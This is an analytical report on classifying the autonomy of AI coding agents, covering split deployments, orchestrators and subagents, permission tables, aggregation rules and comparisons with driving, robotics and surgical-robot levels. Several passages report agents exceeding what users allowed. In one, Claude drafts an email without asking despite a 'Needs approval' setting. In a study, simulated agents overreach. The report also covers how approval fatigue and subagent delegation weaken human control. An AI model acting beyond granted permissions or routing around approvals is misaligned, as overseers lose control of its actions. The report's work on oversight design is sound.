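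*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would lower the level automatically when new tests or evidence from live use push a measure past its limit, for example after a model upgrade. The billing company's agent could then lose permission to run migrations until it passes its tests again. This is faster than a certificate, but it can only respond to problems that the tests measure. *Soei* also grants levels for classes of task, so it doesn't rely on the deployment alone.

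### Splitting one deployment into several

The company can deal with the mixture by dividing its deployment into narrower ones, each with its own credentials:

| Deployment | What it can reach | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The repository and test data | L3 |
| Customer records | A read-only view of the live database | L1 |
| Releases | The release system, behind an approval gate | L4 |
| Customer messages | The list of corrected charges and the email account | L5 |

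These deployments match the four tasks that the company could define by their results, but their boundaries are much firmer. The coding agent can't email a customer by mistake, because it has no email account. Each deployment has one arrangement with its user, like a vehicle designed only for driverless operation. A certificate for each deployment would also be informative. If the company gave the records agent write access behind an approval gate, its certificate would change from L1 to L4, which the single certificate would not show.

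The split makes more work for the company, which has to maintain four sets of instructions and credentials, and for the engineer, who has to make four requests and carry information between the agents. The agent that writes to customers no longer has information about how the bug arose unless someone provides it, so its explanations may get worse.

Splitting a deployment also increases the number of renewals. Suppose a year brings 12 model updates and eight tool changes, all requiring renewal, and each tool change affects only one deployment. The undivided deployment needs 12 + 8 = 20 renewals. With four deployments on the same model, the company needs (4 × 12) + 8 = 56, although each covers less. It could reduce that number by sharing test results among the four, since Hsu and colleagues accept pooled evidence about common capabilities. However, they still require a profile for each deployed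 combination, because capabilities can fail in new ways when they work together.

If the company let the four agents call one another to save the engineer's time, mistakes could pass between them as easily as information. The coding agent could send a wrong list of customers to the messaging agent, which would email those customers without anyone having approved the list. The Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so that a provider can't escape the high-risk category by dividing the work among them.

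## Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to subagents, as the main agent does in step 4 of the billing repair. It can do for its subagents what a user normally does for an agent. The subagents have autonomy levels too, but these could describe their relationship with either the engineer or the orchestrator.

### What passes between the agents

In Claude Code, the orchestrator writes a message that sets out the task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent starts with this message, its own standing instructions, a set of tools and usually the project's instruction files. It normally doesn't receive the earlier conversation, so the engineer's instruction to leave the invoice format alone reaches the subagents only if the main agent repeats it. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that receives the whole conversation.

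The subagent normally works in the background while the engineer does something else. When it finishes, the orchestrator gets a final report, but not the files the subagent read or the output of its commands.

A Claude Code subagent doesn't have the tool for asking the user questions, so it can't start a consultation (L3). If an action needs permission, the request appears in the engineer's main session under the subagent's name, and the engineer can act as an approver (L4). The engineer can also open the subagent's transcript and send it new directions. Even a subagent that never requests permission therefore isn't strictly L5, where the user has only an off-switch.

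OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement in Codex as of June 2026:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a subagent | The user or the agent | The user, and in one mode the agent |
| Permissions | Usually the orchestrator's mode | The orchestrator's sandbox and current approval choices |
| Where approval requests go | The user's main session | The user, with a label for the source |
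| Default layers of subagents | 3 | 1 |
| Default number at once | 20 | 6 |

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that a June release added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex can start subagents without being asked. Before that, it started them only on explicit request.

Both products mostly pass the orchestrator's permissions down to its subagents. In Codex, a choice the user makes during the session overrides the defaults in a subagent's file. In Claude Code, if the orchestrator is in auto mode, its subagents are too, whatever their files specify. But a subagent can have more autonomy than its orchestrator, because its file can put it in auto mode when the orchestrator is in the more restrictive Manual mode. A subagent can also have more access, through a connection to an outside service that the orchestrator lacks.

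An orchestrator has less authority over a subagent than the user does. Anthropic lets the orchestrator direct and redirect the subagent's work, but no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending permission request. If a subagent reports that the user has approved something, Claude Code labels the report as coming from the subagent, without the user's authority.

### Autonomy from whom

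For Feng and colleagues, a user can be a person or another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls an agent with specialized medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks the chatbot a question in return, it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange.

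Suppose the medical agent asks how long the symptoms have lasted. The chatbot could ask the patient or answer from something the patient mentioned earlier. The medical agent has consulted its user, the chatbot, in both cases, so its autonomy level is the same, but the patient takes part only in the first.

An agent's level towards another agent can therefore be very misleading about human involvement. Suppose the billing company changes step 4 so that its two subagents can only read the code and suggest edits. Each subagent is at L1 because its user, the main agent, directs the work, decides which suggestions to accept and makes the changes itself. The main agent is at L5 towards the engineer, who can only stop the run.

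Two of the three labels are now L1, and their average is (5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3. With 20 subagents, 20 of the 21 labels would be L1 and the average would be about 1.2. A manager who saw these labels might conclude that someone was closely supervising the work, but no person has approved any of the edits.

A subagent's level can also overstate the autonomy of the whole arrangement. Suppose the main agent consults the engineer before and after each step (L3) and starts a subagent to prepare the 200 customer emails. The subagent is at L5 because it asks the main agent nothing and accepts no corrections while it works. If it only saves drafts, the engineer can still comment on them before the main agent sends anything, so L5 is too high for the arrangement as a whole. If the subagent can send the emails itself, all 200 may go out before the main agent next consults the engineer, and L5 is the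 right warning.

| Arrangement | Subagent towards main agent | Main agent towards engineer | Level towards engineer of the action that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents suggest edits, main agent makes them | L1 | L5 | L5 |
| Subagent drafts emails, main agent sends them | L5 | L3 | L3 |
| Subagent sends emails | L5 | L3 | L5 |

The last column depends on which agent performs the action. Unless a subagent can contact the engineer directly, the engineer can influence it only through the main agent. The subagent's actions are therefore at least as autonomous from the engineer as the highest level on the path between them. In the bottom row, the levels on the path are L5 and L3, so the result is L5.

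The true level can be higher than this minimum. Suppose both links are at L1, the lowest level, and the subagent asks the main agent to approve a change. If the main agent can approve it without asking the engineer, the change goes ahead with no human involvement. Anthropic's rule that an agent's message can't stand in for the user's approval prevents this for actions that need permission, but a subagent could still make an edit that doesn't need permission.

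A level is therefore incomplete without the name of the user it refers to. The same work can be L1 towards the main agent and L5 towards the engineer. Levels between agents are useful to developers making the agents work together. Feng and colleagues point out that in a group of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for an operator to assign it work, while a group of only L5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it difficult to steer, debug or audit. But a customer or an auditor who asks about autonomy usually wants to know what a person can do.

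An orchestrator's approval can make the work safer, since software reviewers sometimes catch mistakes that people miss, but it doesn't make a person more involved in the work. An orchestrator may also be a weak reviewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can pass from one to the next because each request looks acceptable by itself. The agents may also share blind spots, since a Claude Code subagent by default runs on the same model as the agent that started it.

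### Separate categories for cooperation

Driving standards mostly avoid this problem because a car's features engage in turn and none of them is the user of another. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) applies the same principle to heavy vehicles, whose level at any moment depends on which features are engaged.

Vehicles sometimes need to coordinate, for example when two merge into one lane. SAE International wrote a separate taxonomy for this, J3216, rather than adding a Level 6 for cars that cooperate. It first issued J3216 in May 2020 and revised it in April 2025. The taxonomy covers machine-to-machine messages that help a vehicle perform the driving task. The other machine could be another car, a traffic signal or a device that a cyclist carries.

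J3216 sorts cooperation into four classes. VSI Labs' *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023), a consultancy paper based on the 2021 edition, sets them against the driving levels:

| Class | What the machines exchange | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Status-sharing | Where they are and what they detect | Limited | Applies |
| B. Intent-sharing | What they plan to do | Limited | Applies |
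| C. Agreement-seeking | Proposals for a joint plan | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| D. Prescriptive | Directions to follow | Doesn't apply | Applies in specific circumstances |

A Level 4 feature that can negotiate plans with other machines is also Class C, but gaining this ability doesn't raise its level. The level can still limit the class, because a car whose driver directly controls its actions can't commit itself to a joint plan.

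The classes also depend on authority. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, quotes the 2021 edition's requirement that participants have the ability and authority to agree on a plan. Each must still operate competently whatever the others do. Prescriptive cooperation is stricter in that whoever gives the directions needs special permission from a relevant authority, as the police or a road maintenance crew might have, according to ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024).

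A cooperative function can combine classes. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside equipment directs the vehicles (Class D), while the vehicles share their status or seek agreement with each other (Class A or C).

The relationship between a main agent and its subagent could similarly have its own label, such as "prescriptive" if the subagent only follows directions or "agreement-seeking" if it can propose changes to the plan. Levels would then describe only human involvement, which would prevent the misreading in the code-editing example, where L1 sounds like close human supervision.

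But the analogy doesn't provide a level for the group. Each cooperating car keeps its own driving task and usually its own user, and J3216 states that it doesn't imply that a car needs cooperation to drive safely. A subagent may have no user except the agent that started it, and no work to do without that agent. Agents can also start more agents in the middle of a task, while the cars in a group can't create more cars.

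Security standards are also beginning to treat groups of agents separately from single agents. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. (NIST replaced "AI" in the title in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on terminology.) It plans one set of controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, a division it announced with a concept paper in August 2025. The only outline on the project page so far is for predictive AI, so it isn't yet clear how the two sets will differ. Both will cover security rather than autonomy, but the division suggests NIST doesn't expect controls for one agent to be enough for a group.

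### Four ways to classify a group

The billing company could give an autonomy level to each agent, to each link between agents, or to the whole group according to what the engineer can do. It could also adopt a rule that no subagent may have a higher level than the agent that started it. Trouble is likely when an agent starts subagents during a run, when some of the agents come from another developer, or when many run at once.

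| Option | Subagents started during a run | Agents from different developers | Many at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level for each agent | Works only for types defined in advance | Outsiders can read it, but it may not hold for a new user | Many labels, mostly about other agents |
| A level for each link | The parent can set it when it delegates | Each developer knows only some of the links | The number of links can grow quickly |
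| A level for the group, towards a named person | The group's level covers them | Each side needs an accountable person | One label, which can hide an overworked approver |
| No subagent may exceed its parent | Software can enforce it | Both sides must define permissions in the same way | The total can exceed the parent's limit |

#### A level for each agent

This option is the closest to Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates. It suits a subagent with a saved definition, such as a code reviewer that a team uses every week. But a developer can't assign a level in advance to a subagent that the main agent creates during a task, for example to generate sample invoices. The level may also not hold for a new user, such as another company's orchestrator. If the developer tested the agent at L2 with a person who could take over its work, the orchestrator might not be able to do the same.

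#### A level for each link

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to this option. They propose that each delegation specify the subagent's role, limits and exact autonomy. That autonomy can range from carrying out a strict specification to pursuing a broad goal and delegating parts of it. It can also change as the parent gains or loses trust in the subagent. This works well for subagents started during a run, because the parent can record the autonomy level in the same message as the task.

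The number of links is manageable if subagents report only to their parent. A main agent with 20 subagents has 20 links to them and one to the engineer. If all 21 agents could message one another, there would be 21 × 20 ÷ 2 = 210 links between agents, too many for anyone to track.

When a chain includes agents from several developers, part of it may be hidden from some of them. Suppose the billing agent asks a bank's agent to trace some payments, and the bank's agent passes the job to a third company's agent. The billing company has an agreement only with the bank, which may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the bank's agent monitor the third agent and send the billing agent a signed report. The billing agent then has to judge how well the bank's agent monitors others, perhaps by relying on an outside certificate.

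#### A rule that no subagent may exceed its parent

If this rule compares levels between agents, it gives the wrong answer in both billing examples. It allows the code-editing group, because L1 is lower than L5, even though no person takes part. It forbids the subagent that only drafts emails, because L5 is higher than L3, even though the engineer can comment before anything goes out.

The rule makes more sense for permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents may delegate, calls it "attenuation": a subagent may use only a subset of the actions or resources available to its parent. The framework also lets a company limit the length of a delegation chain or require several parties to approve a delegation. Attenuation requires some way to tell whether one set of permissions is smaller than another. Read-only access to a database is clearly less than full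 access to it, but permission to edit code and permission to send email can't be ranked this way. *Overlaying Governance* leaves each field to decide how to rank permissions.

Even a strict subset rule can fail when many subagents run at once. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a person who authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. If the agent started ten subagents and gave each the same limit, none would exceed its parent's permission, but together they could trade $500,000, so the limit has to apply to their combined trades.

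#### A level for the group

To classify a group, the company would ask what the engineer can do about the work, whichever agent performs it. The code-editing group and the group that sends emails through a subagent would then both be at L5. A new subagent doesn't need its own label as long as the group's restrictions apply to it. Claude Code and Codex make this easier to ensure because both bring subagents' approval requests to the same person.

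One label still may not show how thinly that person's attention is spread. If each of 20 subagents asks for approval once every ten minutes, the engineer gets a request every 30 seconds. After 25 minutes the engineer would have seen 50 prompts, by which point testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. With one agent asking at the same rate, 50 prompts would take more than eight hours. The group would be classified as L4, but the approvals would soon mean little. Tomašev and colleagues warn against chains in which people have no real control and serve only to absorb the blame.

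A careless approval can also affect other agents in a group. If the engineer gives one background subagent in Claude Code a session-long approval, it applies to every agent in the session, including the main one. A company that runs many subagents should therefore limit how many can work at once, or restrict most of them to actions that need no approval.

Groups of agents that span companies need more than one name in the label. If a bank clerk approves each step of the payment search, the search is at L4 relative to the clerk but may be at L5 relative to the billing engineer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary authority. Recording both ownership and delegation would at least show whom to ask.

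It wouldn't settle who pays for a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability pass back along the chain of agreements, so that the billing company could hold the bank responsible for an error by the bank's supplier, and the bank could then pursue the supplier. At set points, called "liability firebreaks", in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice its owner would have to accept the liability in advance. Stopping to ask would also lower the group's autonomy at the point where the engineer can no longer see what happens next.

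For the billing company, the group level is the best way to tell people how autonomous the work is, if it names the person and the task. "L5 towards the engineer for editing code, including any subagents" would remain accurate whether the main agent started two subagents or 20. The company should also set permission limits for the group in total, because the label can't stop a subagent from doing too much. Levels for individual links can stay in the technical documents, where the developers who need them will know that the "user" may be another agent.

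## Whether per-task levels produce an unusable matrix

A label such as "L5 towards the engineer for editing code" covers only one kind of work. The billing company would need other labels for customer records, releases and so on, and each might also depend on the agent's tools and where it uses them. This leads to an objection to fine-grained levels:

1. An agent's level depends on the task, the tool, the environment and the stage of the work.
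2. These factors vary independently.
3. Each combination therefore needs its own entry in a table.
4. Nobody can fill in, check or read so many entries.

Suppose the company recognises 40 types of task, gives its agent 15 tools, and has three environments: a test copy, internal systems and live customer systems. The table would have 40 × 15 × 3 = 1,800 entries, or 7,200 with a separate level for each of four stages. Filling in all 7,200 at a minute each would take 120 hours, and every new tool would add 480 entries.

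Fifteen tools is a modest number. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents), an average of about 15 per server. If the billing company connected two more servers of that size, its table would grow to 21,600 entries.

The first premise is sound, since the agent can safely run commands on a test database that it shouldn't run on the live one. The other three are weaker.

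### Combinations that never occur

The matrix doesn't need an entry for every combination of task, tool and environment, because each task needs only some of the tools. For example, the agent has no reason to use the release system when it writes to customers. If each of the 40 types of task needs four of the 15 tools and comes up in two of the three environments, 320 of the 1,800 entries remain (40 × 4 × 2), or 18%.

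However, the agent chooses its own tools, so it may use a combination that nobody expected, such as changing customer records through the shell. The company needs a rule for blank entries. If blank means "allowed", the table gives no protection in the cases nobody thought about, but if it means "ask", the agent will interrupt people whenever it finds a new but harmless way to do something.

### Nine rules instead of 1,800 entries

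Many of the remaining combinations share a level, so they don't each need an entry. The company could sort actions into three classes by their consequences and write one rule for each class in each environment:

| Class of action | Test copy | Internal systems | Live customer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone |
| Easy to undo | Act alone | Act alone | Ask first |
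| Hard to undo | Act alone | Ask first | Leave to the engineer |

Anyone can read these nine rules in a minute. But the customer emails and the database migration now fall under the same rule, since both are hard to undo and affect live customers. Under that rule, the engineer would have to send 200 emails by hand. If the company changed the rule to "ask first", the agent could run migrations after a single approval. A tenth rule for email would solve the problem, but the table will keep growing if the company adds many such exceptions.

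Someone also has to put each tool in the right class. Yan had a language model label 100 tools it hadn't seen before, using only their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. Its labels for what each tool does matched the human annotators' exactly for 69% of the tools, and on the main action for 90%. The sample was chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. If it labels 90% of tools correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all 15 of the company's tools correctly is only about 21% (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). One wrong label affects every task that uses the tool. The human annotators agreed closely with one another, so a company with 15 tools should probably have a person label them.

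Broad groups also suit some kinds of decisions better than others. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with various tools. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants were willing to allow everything or refuse everything, so a single rule would have suited them. Only 32% to 44% were willing to do so for shopping, finance and travel, where a mistake could do the most harm. In finance, for example, some participants withheld their social security number but shared their tax filing status.

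Separate decisions for each item were not very accurate either. Wu and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the participant shared data that the request needed or withheld data that it didn't. Nobody got every decision right, and only 18.7% of participants were right at least 90% of the time. Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. If the billing company's staff were no more accurate, they would make many errors in the full table even with enough time to complete it.

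### When people write a few rules themselves

Yan also tested whether a short list of rules helps people control an agent. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

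The group with standing rules had the worst protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. It saw fewer prompts than the group that approved every action (10.9 versus 18), but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, which accounts for five of the 7.1 prompts saved, more than participants' rules did.

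The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people with standing rules approved more overreach. A company administrator who knew the systems well might also write more decisive rules than these participants did. But the result shows a table can be small enough to read and still leave most of the decisions for later.

### Defaults with exceptions

Another way to shorten the table is to let most entries inherit a default. The billing company could make "ask first" the default and list a dozen exceptions, so that 13 entries replace 1,800. But then nobody can tell what one entry does without knowing the others and the order in which the software applies them.

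Claude Code, for example, checks "deny" permission rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). If an administrator denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows the harmless one that lists stored files, Claude Code will block the listing too. Blocking the listing is safe in itself, but the administrator may respond by removing the broad denial, which would be less safe.

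Overlapping permissions can cause the opposite mistake, where the agent keeps access that someone meant to remove. *AC4A* (2026), a research system, attaches permissions to trees of resource types, such as the parts of a calendar. If two permissions both cover October, removing one doesn't revoke access to that month, and the user is responsible for noticing the overlap.

Exceptions also accumulate if people can't easily remove them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Claude Cowork, one of five commercial agents they tested in May and June 2026, users couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when reopened.

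Some of the exceptions people want don't fit into a table of tasks and tools. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain developers' standing instructions to Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in these files had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly one defines a match. A deny rule can enforce a ban on a particular command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls recognise commands and file paths, not the contents of what the agent saves.

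These percentages may understate how useful the controls are, since developers have less reason to write an instruction that a setting already enforces. Even so, a table with 7,200 entries could lack the distinction a developer cares about most.

### Levels computed when needed

The company could avoid writing a table by having software compute each level when the agent needs it. A simple method is to set a separate limit for each task, tool and environment, and apply the lowest of the three. This takes 40 + 15 + 3 = 58 settings instead of 1,800, or 62 instead of 7,200 with the four stages. Yan's prototype for enforcing permissions similarly follows the most restrictive rule when several apply.

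An engineer can predict the result of this method, but the method ignores how the factors interact. If the limit for live systems is L1, the agent can't read live records at L5, even where reading them is harmless. Separate limits for reading private data and sending email also don't restrict the combination of the two. The full table is necessary only if such interactions are common. Otherwise, the company can use the 58 settings and add a few exceptions.

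A model can also predict what the user would decide. Wu and colleagues built one that draws on a user's past choices and those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of all decisions correctly, and 94.4% of the 25.9% where it was most confident. Out of 1,000 requests, it would make about 149 mistakes if it decided all of them, or about 15 if it decided only the 259 it was most confident about and left the other 741 to the user. Because the model predicts what people would choose, it can also repeat their mistakes, which the same study found are common.

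People may not know in advance what such a system will do. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for a tool in Claude's chat product, but Claude created an email draft without asking, explaining that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but a user with that setting couldn't tell beforehand which actions would require approval. Michael and Roesner also found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can't easily inspect or control.

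### ALFUS: scoring missions on three axes

Robotics researchers tried to combine many factors into autonomy levels well before today's AI agents existed. NIST dates the start of its project, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), to a 2003 working group of US government agencies. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe a method that scores missions on three axes:

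- **Human independence** is how far the system can work without people. This axis alone is the autonomy level.
- **Mission complexity** depends on features such as the number of subtasks, the precision required and the amount of coordination.
- **Environmental complexity** depends on features such as terrain, weather and obstacles.

The last two axes provide context for the first. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, but the working group didn't think this alone made it highly autonomous.

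To score a mission, an evaluator chooses the relevant metrics, divides the mission into smaller and smaller tasks, and scores the smallest tasks on each metric. Weighted averages then give scores for the larger tasks and finally for the mission. In one example from a reconnaissance mission, a vehicle must move to a position at a safe distance. This task scores 6 and 8 on two complexity metrics weighted 1 and 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8.

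This calculation divides by the number of metrics instead of their total weight, so two scores of 10 would give 11, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Dividing by the total weight of 2.2 would give 7.1 for the example. The working group hadn't yet decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

The framework lists about 17 metrics, so a mission with 40 of these smallest tasks would need about 680 scores. Some metrics were also hard to measure. For example, evaluators could rate an operator's mental workload as low, medium or high, but the group had no agreed way to tell these ratings apart. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the axes overlap and that comparing different programmes might not be feasible. They also thought combining the axes into a single number would probably oversimplify.

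The terminology of ALFUS spread more widely than its scores. ASTM International standards, a Defense Department safety guide and a search-and-rescue robot project all used or cited it. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme worked closely with the ALFUS group, but its lead contractor defined five levels, from remote control to autonomous, by describing the roles of people and machines instead of calculating scores. The group had a spreadsheet for calculating scores but had paused updates until members could agree on the metrics.

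NIST reports that the project moved to an SAE committee in January 2008. A later teaching page, roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, describes ALFUS as a model of how to combine different tests, rather than a test itself. This probably helps explain why the scores didn't catch on. A programme could adopt the terms immediately, but it had to choose its own tests, scales and weights before it could calculate a score.

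### A case against levels altogether

The US military's experience with levels led its own advisers to recommend abandoning them. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Defense Department had funded, and concluded that they didn't help designers. It gave four main reasons:

- Levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.
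- They suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. In practice, it performs several functions at once, and people may control some of them while the computer controls others.
- Developers treated the levels as a roadmap and built functions to reach the next one. The resulting systems coped badly with unexpected conditions and needed extra staff to fill the gaps.
- The military services spent considerable time and money debating definitions.

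The Defense Science Board proposed examining each design from three points of view instead. The first is that of the user, who may be the vehicle's operator, a team leader or the mission commander. The second is the phase of the mission, since takeoff may call for a different division of work than flight or landing. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as the one between performing best under expected conditions and adapting well to surprises.

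This proposal still produces a matrix. The report names about nine functions across the three kinds of user, such as operating sensors, replanning the mission and managing contingencies. Recording who performs each function in each of three phases would take about 27 entries (9 × 3), which is manageable, and each entry would describe a division of work instead of a rank.

The objection to assigning one level to a whole mission is convincing, and it applies equally to the billing repair, where the engineer's role changes several times. But it is a reason to use smaller units rather than to give up levels. The complaint about roadmaps is about people treating a higher level as an achievement, which SAE J3016 also warns against. The objection about wasted money is harder to dismiss, because a company that classifies every task could also spend more time arguing about labels than improving its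 agent.

The proposal was still circulating within the Defense Department three years later, when Bornstein (2015) presented it to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. That shows continued interest, but not that designers used the proposal or that it improved their systems.

### How large a table each reader can use

The fourth premise, that nobody can use so many entries, depends on who needs the table. The Defense Science Board distinguished between commanders, operators and developers, who face different problems with autonomy. Huang and colleagues similarly meant the broad summaries in ALFUS for communication and setting requirements, and the detailed scores for building and testing systems. The billing company's agent also has several kinds of reader, and these sizes are rough estimates of what each can handle:

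| Reader | What the reader needs to know | Manageable size |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to do now, and when that will change | The current level and a short list of tasks |
| Buyer | How a few products differ | About ten rules per product |
| Auditor | Whether the settings match company policy | Hundreds of entries, using samples |
| Program | Whether to allow the next tool call | All 7,200 entries, or many more |

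An auditor could check a random sample of 300 entries. If none were wrong, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the table's 7,200 entries were wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But 1% is 72 entries, and one of them might let the agent change live customer records without approval. The auditor should check every entry for serious actions on live systems and sample only the rest.

A program can look up one entry among thousands almost instantly, so the size of the table matters only to the people who write or read it. The company could maintain the nine rules and a few exceptions by hand and let software generate the full table from them. A mistake in one rule would affect many entries, but correcting the rule would fix them all. When the agent stops for approval, the software could show the engineer which rule applied, so the engineer would never have to search the table.

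## One public label for many levels

Most people who ask how autonomous an agent is want a short answer, even though software can search a table with thousands of entries. A buyer comparing five products can remember five levels more easily than five tables. An insurer has to set a premium before the agent has done any work, so it needs a category to price. A law that imposes duties on "highly autonomous" agents needs a threshold that each agent either meets or doesn't. A news report has room for only a few words about an agent's autonomy.

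An agent that works at several levels needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one label for these readers. Depending on the rule, the billing agent's label could be anything from L1 to L5.

### What each aggregation rule conceals

The eight steps of the billing repair are at levels 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 4 and 5.

| Rule | Result | What it conceals | Who would prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | L5 | The engineer's control of the migration | A vendor selling independence, or a cautious buyer |
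| Lowest | L1 | The 200 emails that nobody checks | A vendor trying to avoid regulation |
| Average of all steps | 4.1 | Both extremes | Whoever divides the work into steps |
| Most common | L5 | Any rare step, however serious | A vendor whose agent does a lot of routine work |
| Average of the migration, deployment and emails | 3.3 | The engineer's very different roles in the three | Whoever decides which steps are consequential |

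The averages are the least useful results. SAE J3016 bans fractional levels for driving, and the same reason applies here because 4.1 doesn't correspond to any role the engineer has. The average also depends on how someone counts, even when the agent does exactly the same work. Weighting each level by the minutes spent on it in the invented timeline gives 3.5 instead of 4.1. Counting each of the 200 emails as a separate step gives almost 5.0, and splitting the migration into two steps at L1 gives 3.8.

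To compare the rules, suppose the company adds an approval gate for customer emails, which moves step 8 from L5 to L4. This is probably the most valuable change it could make, but the highest, lowest and most common levels stay the same. The average of all steps falls only from 4.1 to 4.0, and the average of the three consequential steps from 3.3 to 3.0.

A better rule is to take the highest level among the consequential steps. That label would fall from L5 to L4, and the L5 steps that only read or edit code wouldn't affect it. But if the company kept sending emails at L5 and also let the agent run migrations unattended, the label would stay at L5 despite the change. Someone also has to decide which steps are consequential, and a vendor shouldn't make that decision alone.

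### Surgical robots rated by their most autonomous function

Medical researchers have already tried giving one level to machines with several functions. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 database records, identified 49 robots, and rated each on a scale that describes the surgeon's role:

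| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's direct and continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Proposes plans for the individual patient, then carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | Chooses the best plan itself and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 |
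| 5 | Plans and performs the whole procedure without needing approval | 0 |

Because manufacturers had designed 73% of the robots for a variety of procedures, Lee and colleagues gave each robot the level of its most autonomous capability. They also grouped older models with the newest version from the same company, so a hospital's older model might be less autonomous than its label suggests.

Under this rule, low labels are more informative than high ones. If a robot is at Level 1, none of its functions is above Level 1. A regulator can therefore tell from the review whether any cleared robot has reached Level 4. A Level 2 or 3 label shows only that at least one function is that autonomous. Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, is at Level 2 and has automated camera control. A patient who saw only the label couldn't tell whether the robot moved the camera or the scalpel by itself.

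The label also doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. One Level 3 robot removes bone in knee and hip surgery, while another extracts hair follicles for transplants. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the levels don't fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

Later papers show how easily a level can be separated from the function it was assigned for. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 86% and 6% figures but describes the Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing. The three robots in the review milled bone, took prostate biopsies and extracted hair follicles. *Surgery 4.0* describes robotic bone milling as a level 4 action, although Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. On their scale, the two levels differ in who selects the plan, which is easy to miss when looking only at the cutting.

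### What is lost before anyone aggregates

Even a perfect aggregation rule would start from levels that have already lost information. Miller objected in the 2018 debate with Kaber that a few discrete steps leave out details that designers need. For example, one L4 agent might request approval for every payment and another only for payments over $10,000. Both have the same label, but the second could make a hundred payments of $9,000 without approval.

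*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* points out that levels, which describe "who does what", also leave out "how to work together". A driver who supervises an automated car has to stay attentive through long periods of boredom and keep practising manual driving in case the automation fails. A level specifies that the driver supervises, but not how to do it well.

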